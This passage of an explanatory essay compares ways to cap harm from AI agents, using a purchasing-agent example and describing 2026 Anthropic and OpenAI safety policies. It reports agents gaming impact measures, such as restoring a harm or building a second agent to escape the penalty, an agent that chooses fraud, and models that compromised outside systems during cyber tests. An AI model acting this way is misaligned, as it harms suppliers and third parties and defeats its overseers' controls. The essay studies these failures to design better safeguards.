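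*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looks at the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, the new policy would be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost. The paper reports that its method gives more harmless answers than Safe RLHF and is similarly helpful.

However, this makes the limit relative again. If the company switches to a reference policy that causes disasters more often, the limit allows the new policy to cause them more often too. The condition used in training is also weaker than the ideal one, because it requires a minimum total improvement across the distribution but doesn't subtract anything where the new policy is worse. A policy could pass by making common harms milder, even if it made rare ones more severe.

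A simpler remedy is a second absolute limit, such as requiring that each order have at most a one-in-a-million chance of losing more than $1 million. The company would need about three million trials without such a loss to confirm this directly.

### Harms that nobody has listed

A cost limit covers only the harms in the cost function. Impact measures are meant to cover the rest by penalizing large changes of any kind.

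Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein made an early proposal in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They compare the world if people switched the AI on with the world if they didn't, using a huge number of variables, most of them unrelated to the task. The AI's penalty grows with the difference between the two worlds. An AI that puts a supplier out of business would change many of these variables.

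But useful work changes the world too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest ways to allow a chosen effect. In one example, people need two coordinates to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, and a different AI calculates each one. Each AI acts as if the other's answer will be wrong, so neither expects its own answer to have much effect.

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes an agent for making situations harder to reach. Breaking a vase gets a penalty because situations with the vase whole can no longer be reached, while moving the vase gets little or no penalty.

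Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), looks at the agent's own abilities. Designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. An action's penalty depends on how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them, in either direction. In our notation, the agent maximizes

U(a) − λ × Σ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Vᵢ(nothing)

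where Vᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a, Vᵢ(nothing) is the same after doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to buy desks, printers and paper in future, and the agent's attainable values for them add up to 200 points. Taking bids barely changes these values. Making a false promise would lose the agent a supplier and change them by 60 points. With λ set to $20,000, the agent takes bids.

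| Agent | Action | Change | Share of total | Savings minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, 200 points | Take bids | 4 | 2% | $1,600 |
| Weaker, 200 points | False promise | 60 | 30% | −$1,000 |
| Stronger, 2,000 points | Take bids | 4 | 0.2% | $1,960 |
| Stronger, 2,000 points | False promise | 60 | 3% | $4,400 |

The stronger agent can achieve ten times as much, so the same loss of a supplier is a tenth as large a share of its total, and it chooses fraud. If its fraud did ten times the damage, changing the values by 600 points, it would receive the same penalty as the weaker agent. This version of the penalty is therefore relative to capability, because the formula divides by what the agent can attain.

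If the company divided by a fixed number instead, the penalty could grow as the agent got stronger, because a stronger agent's ordinary actions may change its abilities more. If taking bids changed those abilities by 40 points and the divisor stayed at 200, the penalty would be $4,000, and the agent would do better to buy nothing.

### What to compare the world with

An impact measure also needs a comparison state, and each of the obvious choices can create bad incentives.

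| Comparison state | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | The agent may stop other people from changing things |
| The world if the agent had never acted | After preventing a harm, the agent may cause it again |
| The world if the agent does nothing from now on | The agent has no reason to undo a harm it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the second row with an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

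The third choice, which attainable utility preservation uses, avoids this. But under it, a purchasing agent that has signed a bad contract would treat the coming losses as part of the baseline, so the penalty for signing has to include those losses.

Armstrong has pointed out that an agent can also get around the measure by building a second agent. If the first agent keeps its own abilities the same, it gets little penalty, whatever the second agent does. The measure can also miss harms to other people. For example, faulty chairs could injure someone without changing how well the agent can buy printers.

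### Limiting how much the agent achieves

The company could also stop the agent from achieving too much, for example by discarding the highest-scoring actions, which are the most likely to exploit the score. If the company removes the top 1% of the human buyers' actions and the agent chooses from the next 10%, half the orders go to the unchecked seller and half to bidding. The agent then saves $2,500 on average with a hidden cost of $250, while the ordinary quantilizer saves $2,800 with a hidden cost of $4,250.

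This works because fraud makes up exactly 1% of the buyers' orders. If a new base policy committed fraud in 5% of orders, removing the top 1% would leave four percentage points of fraud in the next 10%, so the agent would commit fraud 40% of the time. This cutoff is also a relative limit, because it is set as a fraction of the base policy. The company could instead exclude any order that saves more than $4,000, but that would also exclude honest ideas, such as combining orders to save $6,000.

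In Jobst Heitzig's *Aspiration-based designs*, a series of posts on LessWrong, the designer gives the agent a target for the expected total of some quantity, and the agent doesn't try to exceed it. For each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach. It then chooses, randomizing if necessary, among actions that keep the target within reach, and adjusts the target for the next step.

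An agent whose target is to save an average of $2,000 an order has no reason to save $10,000 when a better model makes that possible. It also has no reason to take extreme measures to make success certain, because the target is only an average.

However, there may be harmful ways to meet the target. Always taking bids saves $2,000 with no hidden cost. Committing fraud in 40% of orders and paying list price in the rest also saves $2,000 on average, with an expected hidden cost of $16,000. Both policies meet the target, so the agent needs other criteria to choose between them. Heitzig's designs use such criteria to choose among the policies that meet the target. The criteria can include the impact measures above, which have the problems already described. If honest buying could no longer save $2,000, the agent could meet the target only by doing harm, so the company would also have to lower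 the target.

### Targeted impact

Taylor suggested that a quantilizer could have a large effect in one area without having a large effect everywhere. In MIRI's summary, designers would specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact, and it might then gain much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

Jermyn doubts that this is a separate method. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, he writes that Taylor's argument ends with the same condition as ordinary quantilization, so the two seem to produce the same algorithm. He can't see where the improvement comes from and asks readers to explain it.

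The improvement may be due to the task itself. When a better base policy combined orders, the ordinary quantilizer stopped committing fraud because the best actions happened to be harmless, but its guarantee was no stronger. If the company can specify the area that the agent must leave alone, directly limiting the expected harm in that area seems to give the company more protection.

### When the predictions are wrong

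All these methods depend on predicting effects, and an agent that searches for good plans will tend to find the ones whose harm the predictions underestimate.

Suppose a set of very profitable plans would each cause $2,000 of expected harm, twice the company's ceiling. The estimates of harm are right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $500. About 2.3% of the plans will appear to meet the ceiling. If the agent can think of ten such plans, there is a 21% chance that at least one passes. If it can think of 1,000, about 23 pass. A more capable agent can therefore find more plans that exceed the ceiling but appear to meet it, even if the ceiling and the accuracy of the estimates stay the same.

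*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies a related problem in general terms. An agent's world model predicts how actions change the world. The paper calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second is actually better. If an agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy correctly or predicts the same value for all of them.

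Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. For reward hacking, by contrast, earlier work showed that a finite list of policies usually allows an imperfect reward that is safe.

The result counts even a tiny mistake between two nearly equal policies, so it is less alarming than it may sound. The paper therefore also defines a tolerance for small mistakes, and derives a planning horizon within which the agent stays inside that tolerance. The horizon is limited because errors build up. If a model has a 0.1% chance of mispredicting each step, it has about a 10% chance of going wrong somewhere in 100 steps, and a 63% chance in 1,000. So a company may be able to trust predictions about a single order but not about a year of purchasing.

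### Blocking actions that might cause harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that accounts for such errors. Before each action, a separate system estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it considers several hypotheses about the world and gives extra weight to those that predict more harm.

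For example, suppose there are three hypotheses about how a supplier would respond to an aggressive demand. They started with equal weights, and past dealings have changed the weights to those in the table.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is relaxed | 90% | 0.01% |
| The supplier is careful | 9% | 0.02% |
| The supplier sues readily | 1% | 5% |

The weighted average is about 0.06%, so if the threshold were 0.1%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the demand. The cautious version uses the highest figure from any hypothesis that is still plausible, which is 5%, so it blocks the demand.

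The guardrail can count a hypothesis as plausible if it keeps at least 1% of its starting weight, which here means a weight of at least 0.33%. The chance that the true hypothesis ever falls below this cutoff is at most 1%, so it remains under consideration with a probability of at least 99%. As long as it does, the true risk of an allowed action is never above the threshold.

The guardrail works much like the pessimistic imitator, but its hypotheses are about harm rather than what people would do. It therefore doesn't need a trusted base policy, and it can allow a safe action that no buyer has ever thought of.

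But its conditions are demanding. The true hypothesis has to be on the list, and designers have to define the harm. Weighing every plausible hypothesis before each action would take far too much computation for a realistic model of the world, so any practical version would have to approximate, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the approximation missed an alarming hypothesis. A guardrail that considers many hypotheses may also block nearly everything, since some plausible hypothesis will predict harm from almost any action.

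The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk adds up. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 actions, the company would need a threshold of about one in 100,000.

Also, blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, studied a simulated drone and a cart balancing a pole, where doing nothing leads to a crash. They first trained a separate safety policy in simulation, which took over when the main policy's next action looked too risky. The safety policy has to take over early enough, because it can't recover from some states.

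Similarly, once a purchasing agent has signed a contract, the company may be in breach if the guardrail blocks the first payment, so the guardrail has to assess the whole contract before the agent signs.

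## Choose a limit and count what it costs

Every limit reduces savings or requires staff time or checking, and a limit that suits one base policy can be a poor choice for another. To compare the limits, we can give the purchasing agent the same job under bases A and B, then work out how much harm each limit permits and how much money the company gives up.

### Four limits on the same agent

Suppose an order is equally likely to save any amount from $0 to $4,000 under base A, and from $0 to $6,000 under base B. As before, A makes an error in one task out of 10,000, and each error costs $10,000. B makes an error in one task out of 100,000, and each costs $10 million. A tenth of B's errors are bad contracts and the rest are overspending. We assume errors always rank among the orders that save the most, which is the worst case for a quantile limit, and that some harmless orders save just as much.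 One request in 20 costs more than $50,000 to fill. If a limit stops the agent from filling it, a human buyer fills it at list price, with no hidden cost.

Under a quantile limit, the average saving is M(1 − q/2), where M is the most an order can save. The expected harm is at most C/q, where C is the base policy's expected harm. Lost savings in the table are relative to an agent with no limit, which always saves M.

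| Limit | Most expected harm, A | Savings given up, A | Most expected harm, B | Savings given up, B | What the company must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, q = 0.01 | $100 | $20 | $10,000 | $30 | Nothing to apply it, but C to know the harm |
| Indexed limit, q = C/$1,000 | $1,000 | $2 | $1,000 | $300 | C, for each new base policy |
| $50,000 spending cap | $9,500 | $200 | $9.5 million | $300 | Payments |
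| Effect cap of $1,000 | $1,000 | about $0 | $1,000 | about $0 | The harm from every possible order |

With the fixed limit, moving from A to B raises savings by about $1,990 a task and permitted harm by $9,900. The spending cap does badly on its own because the agent can still sign a bad contract on every order. The effect cap appears to cost almost nothing, but only because the table is calculated as if the company could estimate every harm correctly.

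Indexing works well for B, where tightening q from 0.01 to 0.1 costs $270 a task and removes $9,000 of permitted harm. For A, the same rule allows q to fall to 0.001, which would gain the company $18 and permit another $900 of harm. The rule gives the loosest acceptable limit, and the company may want a tighter one. If it maximizes savings minus permitted harm, the best choice is

q = √(2C/M)

which is about 0.022 for A and 0.18 for B. Savings minus permitted harm are then about $3,910 a task with A and $4,900 with B, so the better model is worth having if the company tightens the limit.

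### Useful orders blocked

These costs depend heavily on how savings are distributed across B's orders. If savings are spread evenly, the best tenth of orders is nearly as good as the best hundredth, so tightening q from 0.01 to 0.1 costs only $270 a task. If most orders save little and a few save a great deal, following an exponential distribution with the same $3,000 average, the same change costs about $6,900 a task. It is still worthwhile here because it removes $9,000 of permitted harm, but the margin is much smaller.

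The effect of a limit on performance also varies across experiments with constrained reinforcement learning. Safe RLHF made answers both less harmful and more helpful, and conformal policy control slightly improved the sequence designs. But the version of constrained policy optimization that never breaks its limit learns too slowly to be practical. Limits seem to reduce performance little when the unrestricted agent was wasting effort on bad actions, and much more when they must hold at every step.

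### Asking people for help

Some limits save money by using people's time. The pessimistic imitator asked for help with about 4% of its recommendations, and consensus sampling abstained on 37% of prompts in its strictest setting. If a buyer spends half an hour on each of these cases, at a cost of $30, these rates add about $1.20 and $11 to the average order.

That is cheap compared with the savings, but somebody has to be available to answer. A company whose agents place 10,000 orders a day would get 400 questions a day at the lower rate, enough to occupy 25 people full time. Some discounts would also expire before anyone answered.

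### Measurement and false confidence

A payment processor can enforce a spending cap at almost no cost. A company that enforces a quantile limit by sampling needs about 100 drafts per order at q = 0.01 and ten at q = 0.1. If each draft costs $1 in model use, tightening the limit from q = 0.01 to q = 0.1 saves $90 on drafts, which offsets part of the $270 in lost savings.

Measuring C is expensive. Justifying q = 0.1 for B would take an audit of 300,000 tasks, which costs $300,000 at $1 a check, and B would usually fail it. A company that places 250 orders a year gains only about $250,000 a year by moving from A to B, even if it picks the best q for each.

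Changing q because of a bad measurement of C can permit more harm than leaving q alone. Suppose the company checks 100,000 of B's tasks and finds no errors, as 37% of such audits would. It concludes that B is about as safe as A, puts C at $1 and sets q at 0.001. The limit now permits $100,000 of expected harm per task, ten times as much as if the company had left q at 0.01. The company would avoid this mistake by using the 95% upper bound, which would put C at $300 and q at 0.3.

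The effect cap can fail more completely. If the company's cost estimates leave out bad contracts, the cap permits a $10 million bad contract on every task, because the estimated harm stays below $1,000. A quantile limit of 0.1 would hold such contracts to one task in 100,000, or $100 a task on average, even if nobody had anticipated them.

### When competitors don't have the same ceiling

Suppose a vendor sells agents built on B to many companies and tightens q from 0.01 to 0.1, while a rival sells similar agents with q at 0.001. The rival's agents used to save customers $27 more per order than the vendor's, and now they save about $300 more. Customers can see these savings but not the hidden harm.

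Permitted harm per task falls from $10,000 to $1,000 for each customer who stays with the careful vendor and rises to $100,000 for each customer who moves to the rival. If more than about 9% of customers move, total permitted harm goes up.

This calculation depends on the rival being more dangerous than the vendor was before it tightened its limit. If the rival's q were 0.01, total harm couldn't rise no matter how many customers moved. The vendor would still lose business, which is a commercial reason not to tighten the limit rather than a safety one.

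Any limit can put a company at a disadvantage, but an absolute ceiling is especially likely to, because it may require the company to hold a model back while its competitors release theirs. A fixed relative limit lets the company adopt each better model, but permits more harm each time.

Two AI developers made decisions about such ceilings in 2026. Neither involved quantilization, so they are evidence about the drawbacks of ceilings but not about whether relative limits work.

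### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. This limit took no account of competitors. *Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, completely rewrote the policy and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

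Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, applies its main commitments to models that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race where some competitor can't make that argument.

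The policy's reasoning resembles the vendor example. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also identifies this collective action problem as the main justification. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

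The pledge's obvious weakness is that it lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Each company can also point to the others as its reason for continuing.

Anthropic still has to publish an assessment of its absolute risk every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, it must explain the comparison. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. This marginal standard has the same problem as limits set relative to a base policy, because as competitors' models become more dangerous, Anthropic's can too without looking worse by comparison.

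Besides competition, measurement was a difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to put into measurable terms.

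Anthropic has since slowed down anyway, as its policy had always allowed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and described the six weeks added to training as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. The company had gone public that same month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

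Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can get others to adopt safer practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He wants legislation to help set the pace. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that racing to lead on safety induces others to race as well. If so, companies that cite competitive pressure as a reason to loosen their ceilings also add to that pressure.

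### OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted one kind of ability in Astra instead of stopping the whole model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyberattack abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had them. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, "critical" can mean that a model finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and builds working attacks on them without human help.

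OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers, and planned to widen access for people who defend computer systems. It had already paused some training for two weeks and delayed one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training: Astra's abilities, and an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents compromised outside systems during a cyber test.

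The drawbacks are similar to the purchasing company's. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review it and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Testing also took extra work. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already seen the test material, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.

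OpenAI ran tests that tempted models to break into forbidden systems instead of doing their assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did, though the models might rank differently on other tests. But even if Astra is less inclined to attack anything on its own, a user can direct it to. This is a good reason to restrict a dangerous ability directly, however well the model behaves without such instructions.

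OpenAI later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says hurt its competitive position. The statement calls for shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. It suggests basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Developers could probably compare perplexity more easily than expected harm, but like other general capability scores, it doesn't show how often a model attempts something harmful. Under OpenAI's proposal, permission to pass the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

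### Which harms suit which limit

Few alternatives do better than a relative limit when the company trusts its base policy but can't list everything that might go wrong. With A, the fixed limit costs $20 a task and keeps expected harm at or below $100, including kinds of harm nobody has considered. An effect cap doesn't protect against unforeseen kinds of harm. Impact measures are meant to, but they don't reliably distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

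A ceiling is better when a single harm is large and easy to measure. The payment system can detect and refuse a $10 million payment, no matter what the base policy is or how often it makes such errors. The company doesn't need to audit 300,000 tasks to know that the ceiling works.

Most companies will face both kinds of harm, and the limits work well together. Suppose the company starts with B and q = 0.01, then adds the $50,000 spending cap. To cap the effects of contracts, it also has a buyer estimate the most it could lose on each one and reject any that put too much at risk. The buyer catches nine out of ten bad contracts. A tenth of the agent's orders involve a contract, and each review costs $30.

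| Limits on the agent with base B | Most expected harm | Savings given up and staff time |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.01 | $10,000 | $30 |
| q = 0.01 and the spending cap | $993 | $329 |
| q = 0.01, the spending cap and the contract cap | $138 | $331 |
| q = 0.1, the spending cap and the contract cap | $14 | $588 |

The three limits in the third row save about $5,530 a task after subtracting all these costs, compared with $4,900 for the best quantile limit alone. With A, the spending cap would not be worth adding, because it would cost $199 and remove only $5 of permitted harm.

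The relative limit also protects the contract review. Without it, the agent could search for bad contracts that the buyer tends to miss, and the nine-in-ten figure would no longer apply. Under B, the buyer misses a bad contract once in 10 million tasks. At q = 0.01, this can happen at most once in 100,000 tasks, even if the contracts the buyer misses save the most money.

Moving from the third row to the last costs $257 and removes only $124 of the harm we have counted. On these figures, tightening q is worthwhile only if harms outside the company's list average more than about $1.55 a task under B. Nobody can measure that average precisely, but the company can judge whether $1.55 seems too high or too low.

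### When to recalculate

These figures hold only for one base policy doing one job with one set of tools. The following events should trigger a new calculation.

| Event | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| A new model, a newer checkpoint or a new prompt | How often the base policy causes harm, and how much |
| A new tool or permission | Which harms the caps cover |
| A longer task, a larger token budget or more copies | How far departures and losses add up |
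| A different kind of order or supplier | Whether the old audit still applies |
| A test that every new model passes | Whether the company can still detect improvement |
| An error or a near miss | Whether the original estimates were right |

Some of these changes look minor but permit much more harm. If the company lets the agent sign contracts without the buyer's review, the maximum expected harm rises from $138 to $993 a task, even with the same model and q. If the agent starts handling two related orders as one task, the ratio caps multiply, so q = 0.01 on each order lets a harmful pair become up to 10,000 times as likely as under the base policy.

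Anthropic's policy combines such triggers with a schedule. Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months. An earlier version of the policy required a full round of tests every three months, but Anthropic found that this left teams too little time to improve the tests. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months' worth of improvements made after a model's initial training, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms). For the purchasing company, the events in the table should come first, with a scheduled review to catch unreported changes, such as a supplier starting to use its own AI agent.
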